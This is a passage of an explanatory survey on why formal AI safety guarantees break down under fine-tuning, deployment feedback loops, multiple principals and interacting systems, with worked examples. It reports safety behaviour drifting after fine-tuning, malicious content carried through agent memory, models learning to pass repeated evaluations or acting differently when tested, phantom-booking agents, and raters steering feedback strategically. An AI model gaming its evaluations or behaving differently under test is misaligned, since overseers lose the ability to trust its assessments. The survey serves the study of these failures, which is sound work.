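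Its example is a coding assistant that passes every safety test and then updates its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, which is often true. The assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people. After thousands of conversations it refuses less often, although nobody attacked it, and the evaluators' report no longer describes the system accurately. In January 2026 the Initiative thought that this kind of learning was still fairly far off for the leading models.

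Ordinary updates already cause similar problems. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data for their own purpose. *SafeTune* (2026) presents a software library for measuring and repairing the side effects. It reports how often four small open models refused harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data from up to five fields, such as mathematics, law and programming. The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and field. The same kind of data affected some models much more than others. After training on programming data, one Llama model's refusal rate fell from 78% to 14%, while a Qwen model's fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

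General safety tests can miss important changes caused by fine-tuning. *SafeTune* also covers a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. The model's refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But when asked adversarial lending questions, it used attributes such as sex or religion as a justification in 96% of its answers, up from 67% before fine-tuning. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that fine-tuned models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others.

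A model can also change without its answers showing it. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) took a model that reasons before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of it was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. An operator who tests a model with reasoning on, and later turns reasoning off to save money, could expose users to behaviour that the tests never showed.

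These experiments used small models and measured behaviour rather than testing theorems. They are still relevant to formal guarantees because a proof about a particular set of weights has those weights as a premise, and fine-tuning changes them. Fine-tuning often changed safety behaviour in the experiments too, so a proof about the original model is often not even informal evidence about the fine-tuned one.

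The weights are also only one part of a deployed system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot whose model comes from one organisation and runs on another's computers. A third organisation adds instructions, filters and documents, and users add their own settings. Each can change its part without the others noticing. An agent's memory can also change its behaviour. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warn that memory can carry malicious content from one session into the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers memory an easier problem than the weights, since an operator can delete a stored document but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. A proof can also treat memory as an input and cover everything it might contain.

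### Can anyone check an altered system?

Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily altered agent will ever do something forbidden. The proof follows the one for Rice's theorem, using an agent that commits a forbidden act only if a given program finishes. Nayebi adds that the problem remains undecidable even for agents that can consult the results of current oversight methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a judge.

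The theorem covers every possible alteration, including those an attacker might design. As with Rice's theorem, a developer can avoid it by accepting only updates that come with a proof. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict their agents this way, and instead suggests settling for probabilistic guarantees, backed by measures to detect and respond to failures.

If a checker looks only at a fixed number of steps, and each step has finitely many outcomes, the question becomes decidable because the checker can in principle go through every possible run. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi also claims that a randomised procedure can quickly decide whether the probability of a forbidden act within those steps is exactly zero. This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose an agent reads 100 random bits and misbehaves only if they solve a logical puzzle built into its code. A procedure that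 could quickly tell whether the probability of misbehaviour is zero could also quickly tell whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution, and most computer scientists believe no quick procedure for this exists.

Random runs can quickly establish a weaker guarantee. If the test environment matches the real one, they give, with high confidence, an upper limit on the probability of a forbidden act within the horizon. Neither kind of check covers what happens after the horizon, so an agent that first misbehaves at step 10,001 passes any check of 10,000 steps.

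### When the world changes for unrelated reasons

The power-grid certificate assumed that the frequency falls with probability at most 0.1 each minute. Suppose thousands of households install heat pumps and the probability rises to 0.12. The chance of a disconnection during the day then rises from about 0.000024 to about 0.00011, which exceeds the limit of 0.0001. In the transfer inequality, the heat pumps have increased the distance between the model and the real grid.

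People would have installed the heat pumps whether or not a neural network controlled the batteries. Designers can therefore use past records to estimate how large such changes tend to be. If demand in the worst of the last 30 winters would have raised the probability to 0.12, they can try to prove the property for 0.15 and buy larger batteries if the proof fails. Past records are much less useful for predicting how people will respond to a system that did not exist when the records were made.

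### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard mathematics for one kind of change that a deployed model itself causes. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that people produce once the bank is using that model. Banks usually deal with changing data by retraining, which means choosing the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data that arrived under the previous model:

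$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the size of the error. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1.

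For example, suppose that when a model predicts $\theta$, the outcome averages $1+e\theta$. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average outcome, so each round of retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1+e\theta_t$. For this loss $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, so the condition for retraining to converge is $e<1$.

| Round of retraining | Prediction if $e=0.5$ | Prediction if $e=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
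| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With $e=0.5$, the predictions approach 2, and a prediction of 2 produces an average outcome of 2. With $e=1.2$, each prediction raises the outcome further than the last, so the retrained prediction is always too low. A prediction of −5 would be stable, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

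Retraining can also produce predictions that never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below a half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcomes then gives 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and no single prediction is stable. Something similar could happen at a school that gives extra help only to students it expects to fail, because the help makes the prediction wrong.

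Even when retraining settles, the result may be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. As an invented example, a shop that stocks $\theta$ items pays $\theta^2/2$ in storage fees and earns $0.75\theta$ on each item, because a fuller shop attracts more customers. If it stocks 8 items, each earns 6. A retraining rule that treats these earnings as fixed would then choose a stock of 6, which maximises $6\theta-\theta^2/2$. Each item now earns only 4.5, so the next choice is 4.5, and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero, the only stable point. The shop's real profit, $\theta^2/4$, falls from 16 towards 0.

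### The self-undermining claim

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to systems that act repeatedly among many people and other AI systems. The paper calls most current AI research solipsistic because developers treat the world as something that doesn't react. They train on fixed collections of text, adjust the model against a frozen reward model and measure progress on fixed benchmarks.

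The paper opens with an imagined evening in 2027. Three competing AI systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom restaurant bookings so that their users can always get a table. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system does its task well.

The formal part starts from a Markov decision process, in which fixed probabilities $P$ determine the next state. After the release of a policy $\pi$, other actors adapt to it, and the system faces different probabilities $P_\pi$. Trivedi and colleagues define endogenous change as any difference between the two, or a similar change in the reward. The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting loss of performance:

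$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the expected total reward under $P$ and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is the expected total reward under $P_\pi$. A policy is self-undermining if the small change that would most improve its training performance makes its performance after release worse.

Suppose a booking system makes $\theta$ phantom bookings an evening. In the historical data, each one gains its users 1 point. After release, restaurants respond to each phantom booking by overbooking $k$ tables, and each overbooked table loses the users 2 points. Then

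$$J_{\text{train}} = \theta, \qquad J_{\text{deploy}} = \theta - 2k\theta = (1-2k)\,\theta$$

If $k$ is 0.2, ten phantom bookings are worth 10 points in training and 6 after release. The value falls by 4, but another phantom booking would still help the users. If $k$ is 0.8, ten phantom bookings are worth 10 points in training and −6 after release, and each additional one makes things worse. The system is self-undermining whenever $k$ is above 0.5.

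The paper's one proposition generalises this calculation. It assumes that other actors choose their best response to the policy, that their responses change smoothly, that the policy would do better after release if they did not adapt, and that their adaptations harm it. Under these assumptions, the policy is self-undermining if the response is strong enough. The proof is a sketch that uses the chain rule to show that the harm from the response outweighs the direct gain. The proposition's wording requires the response to go in the harmful direction, but its formulas omit this condition. With $k=-0.8$, restaurants would react just as strongly but by overbooking less, and phantom bookings would be worth more after release than in training.

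So the theorem shows that strong, harmful responses make aggressive optimisation backfire, which is close to its assumptions. Trivedi and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that more capable systems provoke stronger and more sudden responses, and that a superintelligence built by current methods is therefore unlikely to cooperate. They use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones.

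Their evidence for endogenous change is strong. People who habitually navigate by GPS form weaker mental maps, insurers' monitoring of drivers may change how people drive, and search engines and the people trying to game them have adapted to each other for decades. But much of this evidence doesn't show self-undermining as they define it. A driver who can no longer find the way unaided doesn't make GPS less accurate. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, another of their examples, earn more for the firms that use them, while customers pay more. Both cases are better described as showing that a system can perform well by its own measure and still leave people worse off.

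Trivedi and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable system could predict how everyone will respond and plan for it. They argue that no data exist on a situation that has never arisen, that people react to predictions about them, and that there are too many possible combinations. They add that open societies would not accept a system that settled public questions by prediction, even correctly, because affected people must be able to contest decisions. The reply about people reacting to predictions is weaker than it sounds. In the example with $e=0.5$, the outcome depends on the prediction, yet a forecaster who knows $e$ can announce 2 and be right. The difficulty is finding out $e$ before release, which supports the reply about missing data.

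Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test systems against people or programs that adapt during the test. They acknowledge that no existing test meets all their requirements, and a simulated population may not respond as the real one will.

The argument affects formal guarantees less than the paper's title suggests. It undermines a proof that assumes other people will behave as they did before release, but not one that allows any behaviour the model permits, because that proof already covers the ways they adapt.

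### Proving a property for a whole set of changes

The ground robot's guarantee is of this type. It holds for obstacles that move in any way below a top speed, so it still holds if people change their routes because of the robot. The drawback is that the system must be more cautious as the set of permitted changes grows. In the prediction example, if a designer knows only that $e$ is between 0 and 0.5, retraining will settle somewhere between 1 and 2. If $e$ could be as high as 0.9, the upper limit becomes 10, and if $e$ could be 1 or more, there is no upper limit.

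In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a stability result without any such limit on how people respond. Their predictor chooses at random among the models it produced in earlier rounds. It uses a no-regret learning algorithm, meaning that in the long run its average loss is about as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The random mixture of models is then approximately stable. In the example that alternates between 1 and 0, retraining on all past outcomes instead of only the latest ones brings the predictions close to a half.

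The theorem applies to any population response, but it guarantees only that no other single model would have done better on average on the data the mixture itself produces. In the alternating example, a prediction near a half still misses every outcome by about a half. The theorem also does not protect someone who receives a harmful decision from one of the early models in the mixture. For some losses, the remaining error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

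The same idea could apply to changes in the system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A proof could then cover every model within that distance. Choosing a distance that tracks safety is difficult.

The total size of the change in the weights is a poor quantity to bound, as *Lost in Refusal* (2026) shows for a small model. Fine-tuning the model on harmless instructions raised its measured rate of unsafe behaviour in Korean by 14.1 percentage points. Two random changes to the weights, each as large as the change from fine-tuning, had no detectable effect. A bound loose enough to permit the random changes would also permit the harmful one. Applying a quarter of the fine-tuning change still raised the rate by about 4 points.

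A developer can instead limit changes in behaviour, but this also has drawbacks. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) describes a method that selects training examples with few side effects on other behaviour. In a medical setting, most of the examples that improved the model's medical skill also affected other behaviour, such as truthfulness. The method substantially reduced these side effects but also lowered medical accuracy to some extent. It limits only the side effects that its designers thought to measure.

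### Monitors that withdraw a guarantee

An operator can monitor the assumptions behind a guarantee and stop relying on the guarantee when one fails, instead of proving a property for every possible change. ModelPlex does this for a physical machine by comparing sensor readings with the model. For an assumption about probabilities, a monitor needs time to gather evidence.

On the grid, a monitor could count how often the frequency falls. If the probability is 0.1 per minute, it will count about 144 falls a day, and an alarm set at 180 would go off by mistake on roughly one day in a thousand. If the true probability has risen to 0.12, the count will be about 173 a day, and the alarm will go off on only about 30% of days. Counting over a week would detect the rise almost every time, but the grid would run above its permitted risk for that week. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner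 but cause more false alarms, each of which takes the neural network out of use.

A monitor can also measure the wrong quantity. Trivedi and colleagues cite research on automated electricity grids in which many devices responded to the same price signal at once. Suppose the battery controller's price signals have this effect, so that a fall in frequency is 50% likely in the minute after another fall but only 5.6% likely after a minute without one. Falls still happen in 10% of minutes, so the daily count averages 144 and the alarm rarely goes off. But the certificate required a probability of at most 10% whatever had happened before, so it no longer holds. Because falls now come in clusters, the chance of eight in a row at some point in the day, enough to disconnect customers, is more than 40%.

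A monitor that counted consecutive falls would quickly reveal the clustering, because it would record about 72 pairs a day instead of 14. But somebody would have had to think of clustering beforehand to install one.

Sensors cannot check every assumption. A monitor can detect that workers are propping the gates open, but not that the specification left out something they care about. Reading a language model's internal states may reveal changes that its answers do not show. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal readings moved steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, even while the reasoning model's answers stayed the same. Taking such readings requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that researchers do not yet have mature methods for following a model's internal structures as it learns.

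Withdrawing a guarantee helps only if something safe can take over, and releasing the AI system can erode that fallback. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who train with AI suggestions on every scan and gradually lose the ability to read scans alone. If a hospital's monitor then detects that the system has become unreliable and hands the work back to the radiologists, they may no longer be able to do it well. A complete guarantee would also need an assumption about how well people can still do the task, and someone would have to test that assumption regularly.

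### Verifying again after an update

When the system changes in separate versions, its developers can verify each one before releasing it. This can be quick for ordinary software. Dafny checked Moon and Varshney's finished proofs in seconds, although an update may also require a new proof. An update to a neural network usually changes all its weights, so a proof about the old network may help little with the new one.

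Where no proof exists, developers have to repeat the tests, and small changes take many tests to detect. In Kaplan's example, a misalignment rate appears to rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. A tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. Kaplan's own method reliably detects shifts of a few percentage points with far fewer questions. When it finds no change, it gives the largest change it could have missed. The method cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

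Repairs need testing too. In the *SafeTune* experiments, further training raised the worst-affected model's refusal rate from 14% to 99%, but it also changed the model again and may have had side effects.

A model that learns continually has no separate versions, so somebody has to decide how much change requires a new evaluation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if the model is evaluated constantly, the tests become part of what it learns from, and it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Testers could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but the original would keep changing while they worked. The Initiative also suggests separating the parts of a model that carry its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, but notes that nobody has fully developed this idea and that today the same weights do both.

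Re-verification also requires someone to know that something has changed. In the chatbot that Neumann and Singh describe, the company that evaluated the model may never learn that a client has added a new tool, and the client may not know that the model's provider has updated the weights. Either could keep relying on a guarantee after its premises have changed.

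## Can one system be proved good for many people?

A guarantee can also fail when neither the system nor its surroundings change, because the proof assumed one person and the system serves several. The number of people makes no difference for some properties, such as a warehouse robot never striking anybody. A proof that a machine is beneficial is harder to extend to several people, because they want different things and the machine needs a rule for combining their preferences.

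In an assistance game with one person, the person and the machine share a reward, so the person gains nothing by misleading it. When the machine has several principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts, one of them can gain by misleading it. Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that can do one of three jobs, x, y or z. It asks each of them how much each job is worth to them and picks the job with the highest total.

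| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true values | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Bob's true values | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| True total | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Reported total if Alice claims (10, 0, 0) | 13 | 7 | 0 |

If Alice and Bob are both honest, the robot does y, for a total of 11. If Alice claims that x is worth 10 to her and the other jobs are worth nothing, the robot does x. She gets 6 instead of 4, Bob gets 3 instead of 7, and the true total falls to 9. A proof that the robot maximises the reported total would still be valid.

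Giving everyone ten points to distribute doesn't prevent this, since Alice's true values and her false ones both add up to 10. Other formulas fail too. A robot that maximises the smaller of the two people's values would pick y if both were honest, because the smaller value is 4 for y and 3 for x. After Alice's lie it would pick x, because the smaller value for y drops to 0. A robot that maximises the product of the values would make the same two choices.

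Under Russell's test, a machine is provably beneficial if a person can expect more reward with it than without it. This test doesn't determine which job the robot should do either. If no job gets done without the robot, both x and y leave Alice and Bob better off, so both pass.

### Choosing a rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its modern form began with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, about rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and return one ranking for a finite group. Arrow set four conditions:

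1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. The group ranking compares every pair of options and is consistent, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. If everybody ranks A above B, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Only a dictatorship, in which one person's every preference for one option over another becomes the group's, meets all four conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot's rule of adding up values, because that rule uses numbers instead of rankings, but using the rule requires assuming that a 6 from Alice means as much as a 6 from Bob.

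Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual way out is to relax the fourth condition. This leaves many rules, which can disagree. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the majorities between each pair, which here form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It ignores the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B comes first.

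Developers who train a language model on human feedback also use such a rule, whether or not they chose it. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns one score per answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this method behaves when people disagree. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count, so it would choose C here if people compared all the pairs equally often.

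The Borda count violates Arrow's fourth condition, which matters for language models because they produce many rewordings of the same answer. Suppose somebody adds a reworded copy of B that everyone ranks just below the original. With four options, a first place earns three points. B now wins with 47 points to C's 35, although nobody has changed their mind about B or C. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but a designer still has to decide what counts as close.

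Real reward models can't score every answer separately, and this can break even the third condition. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can score one answer above another that everybody prefers.

Conitzer and colleagues, who include Russell, want developers to decide deliberately which rule to use, whom to ask and in what form. They expect this to make systems fairer, catch errors that a narrow group would miss and win wider acceptance. Diverse feedback could make a system inconsistent, as the majority cycle suggests, but they reply that social choice theorists have studied such cycles for decades and have ways to handle them.

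One way is to choose at random using a maximal lottery, which sets the probability of each option so that no alternative beats the lottery on average in a vote. For the 23 people, it would choose B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%. Nash learning from human feedback, a recent training method, is designed to produce such a lottery. Halpern and colleagues report that when people nearly always pick the answer they value more, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst-case total value than a maximal lottery.

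If each person gives only one comparison, no method can identify with certainty which option is worth the most in total. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, then A is worth more in total when everybody cares equally, but B is worth more when the other 40 care ten times as much. The answers are the same in both cases. Asking each person for two comparisons can reveal much more, under some conditions on how preferences vary. Developers can also avoid some conflicts by giving different users different models, but this doesn't help when one decision affects everybody. All these results assume that people answer honestly.

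### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that Alice's opportunity to gain by lying is nearly unavoidable. His theorem covers any procedure in which people's moves, such as votes or reported numbers, together determine the outcome. He called a procedure straightforward if everyone, whatever their preferences, has a move that is at least as good for them as any other, no matter what other people do. A straightforward procedure with three or more possible outcomes is a dictatorship, meaning that one person can bring about any of those outcomes.

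In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. Every straightforward procedure of this type is a lottery over unilateral procedures, in which one person's move alone settles the outcome or its probabilities, and duple procedures, which have at most two possible outcomes. The extension assumes that each move is the best one for a range of preferences, not just for one exact set of values.

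Tossing a coin to decide whether Alice or Bob chooses the job is therefore straightforward. It gives x and y half the time each, for an average total of 10. That is better than the 9 that results from Alice's lie but worse than the 11 that honest reports would give.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies both theorems to machines that learn from people's behaviour. In these games, one robot acts for several people without knowing their rewards, which may differ. Each person demonstrates a sequence of actions, and the robot infers what people want and produces a sequence of its own. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many sequences, so a demonstration counts as a move in Gibbard's sense and the robot's whole learning method counts as a procedure. If people care little about what happens during the demonstrations, only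 the kinds of learning method Gibbard allows can be straightforward.

Somebody might exploit this by exaggerating. Suppose the robot matches the average of the demonstrations, as a common method of inverse reinforcement learning does. Alice wants it to spend 20 minutes an hour in the garden, and Bob demonstrates 10. If Alice honestly demonstrates 20, the robot will spend 15 minutes there, but she can get the 20 she wants by demonstrating 30.

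Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-6 grid with three features that people could value. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration of up to 40 steps, and the robot pooled the demonstrations to infer a single reward. A program searched for the demonstration that would serve one person best, given that this person valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration was best when the other person valued only the first feature, but a misleading one was better when the other person valued only the third.

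Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that finding a good lie takes only polynomial time for this learning method, so the difficulty of the computation can't be relied on to prevent lying. Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it extreme messages.

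### When lying costs too much

The follow-up also proposes a way around Gibbard's theorem. A demonstration is often real work, and doing it badly has a price. Someone who pretends to love gardening has to spend the afternoon gardening. Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Person $i$ now maximises

$$\beta\,R_i(\text{own demonstration}) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\text{robot's actions})\big]$$

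where $\beta$ is the weight of the person's own work relative to what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, any dishonest demonstration loses the person at least $\beta$, while influencing the robot can gain them at most $M$. If $\beta > M$, lying therefore never pays, whatever learning method the robot uses.

The condition is very hard to meet. $M$ has to be an upper limit on the robot's total reward for the person, although Fickinger and colleagues state it as a limit for each step. If the robot takes 40 steps and each is worth up to $M$, the argument needs $\beta > 40M$. If rewards aren't whole numbers, the threshold rises further, to $M$ divided by the smallest gap between a person's best and second-best options, so it has no upper limit if two options can be nearly equal. In Fickinger and colleagues' grid experiment, the strategic person became honest only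 when $\beta$ was above about 100.

In the July paper's version for repeated votes, if options are worth up to 1 and each person's favourite is worth at least 0.01 more than their next choice, each person must do more than 200 rounds of their own work for each action by the robot. Most useful machines would have the opposite ratio, with a short period of learning followed by years of service.

Weaker conditions still reduce the temptation to lie. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and Alice values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If Alice votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, which is worth 0.4. But if she also has to live with the option she votes for, at $\beta = 1$, she loses 0.1 by lying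 and gains only 0.07. Over all possible values, the share of people who could gain by lying falls from 1/3 at $\beta = 0$ to 1/9 at $\beta = 1$. The remaining ninth like their second choice almost as much as their favourite.

Even when everyone is honest, the robot lacks information, because a demonstration reveals only a person's favourite option. If Alice values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues designed a robot that rewards a person for each action only the first time they choose it, which gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking. In the worst case, the best option can still be worth several times what this robot achieves, and the bound on that ratio grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

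### Strategic feedback for language models

People who rate a language model's answers are rarely affected by their ratings, so $\beta$ is close to zero. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who want to steer the final model. They proved that a single strategic rater can make one existing training method produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

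They also proved that, with $k$ raters, any method under which nobody can gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all ten. A dictator picks their own favourite, for an average of 0.1 instead of 0.99. Choosing the dictator at random gives the same average. The loss can be much smaller outside the worst case, as in the coin toss between Alice and Bob, which loses only one point in eleven.

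Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid most of this loss by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each rater's weights on a list of features and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose three people want a thermostat at 18, 21 and 22 degrees. The median is 21, and the person who wants 18 can't lower it by asking for 10, although the same request would lower the average from 20.3 to 17.7. With enough raters and enough data from each, the method comes close to the best policy, and the gain from lying shrinks towards zero. But the proof requires that the model can set every feature independently, which excludes ordinary trade-offs such as the one between a short answer and a complete one.

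Another remedy is payments, and the best-known scheme charges people for the loss their reports cause others. Alice's lie gains her 2 but lowers Bob's value from 7 to 3, so she would have to pay 4, which makes honesty her best choice. This works if everybody values money in the same way, which is doubtful when some people are much richer than others. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists several studies from 2025 that design rules for truthful feedback.

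People can also act strategically by staying silent. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models AI systems that represent the members of a group, where revealing one's preferences is burdensome. Members with conflicting preferences reveal more to influence the decision, while those with similar preferences tend to rely on others to reveal them. As a result, the AI systems may have the least information about the views that people share.

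### When people disagree about the facts

So far Alice and Bob have wanted different things. If they also expect different things to happen, a fixed weighting of their interests is no longer the best they can agree on. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved that when people share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their values, with fixed weights.

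*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) extended this to people with different beliefs. In its example, a robot will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either person, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour, but both would rather bet on it than split the cake equally. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 instead of 20. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) had proved that no robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet.

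The general theorem, which Critch (2017) first derived in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, has the robot judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's weight by the probability they had given to what the robot has since observed:

$$\text{weight}_j \;\propto\; w_j \times P_j(\text{observations so far})$$

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to her. Two independent observations like this would make the weights 81 to 1. Over time the robot comes to serve mainly whoever predicted best, and the other person may end up with almost nothing.

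Both people accept the bet only because each expects to win. Whatever the colour, the bet gives them 30 in total, while splitting the cake would have given them 40. Pareto optimality by people's own beliefs is therefore a weak sense of "good for both". The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and it leaves the starting weights $w_j$ for them to negotiate. Desai and colleagues take both people's beliefs and values as known, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens if someone misstates them.

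### How much communication does agreement take?

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asked how much people who disagree about the facts would have to communicate to reach agreement. In the model, $N$ agents, some human and some AI, may start with different beliefs and exchange messages about $M$ objectives. They agree when, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair's estimates of each objective differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

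Nayebi proved that in some cases every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\ \text{bits}$$

however intelligent the agents are. For five agents, ten objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 1,700 bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is around 200 characters of text. For a thousand agents it is about 8 megabytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but this formula supports that conclusion only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for instance because people need a separate objective for every possible situation.

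The number of situations, $D$, matters more. For a natural class of methods, in which agents first build shared beliefs and each message changes their opinions only gradually, the minimum also grows in proportion to $D$. That number doubles with every yes-or-no fact needed to describe the world. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, within on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\ \text{messages}$$

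With the same five agents and ten objectives, and $\delta$ also 0.01, the second term alone is about $8 \times 10^{15}$. The procedure shows that agreement is possible in principle, but nobody could use it. Nayebi therefore recommends settling on a short list of objectives and concentrating oversight where mistakes would do the most harm.

These bounds assume honest messages, and Nayebi notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder. They also cover only agreement about estimates, where all agents estimate the same objectives and differ only in their information and beliefs. Alice and Bob could agree exactly on what each job is worth to each of them, but Alice would still want x and Bob would still want y.

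## Do guarantees for single systems add up when systems interact?

Alice and Bob could stop arguing over one robot by each buying their own. Neither robot would then need a rule for combining two people's wishes, and a developer might prove each one good for its owner. But the robots would share a house and an electricity supply, and two proofs about individual robots don't automatically amount to a proof about the pair. In computer science, composition means deriving a guarantee for a group of systems from guarantees for its members. It can fail because the proofs rely on incompatible assumptions or because the owners' interests conflict.

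### Two proofs about one power line

Suppose a power line with a capacity of 100 kilowatts supplies two depots that charge electric vans. Each depot has a controller that never draws more than 60 kilowatts. Each controller's developer proves that the line stays within its capacity, assuming that everything else on it draws at most 40 kilowatts. When both depots charge at full power, they draw 120 kilowatts and overload the line. Both proofs are still correct, but neither applies, because each depot is drawing more than the 40 kilowatts assumed in the other's proof.

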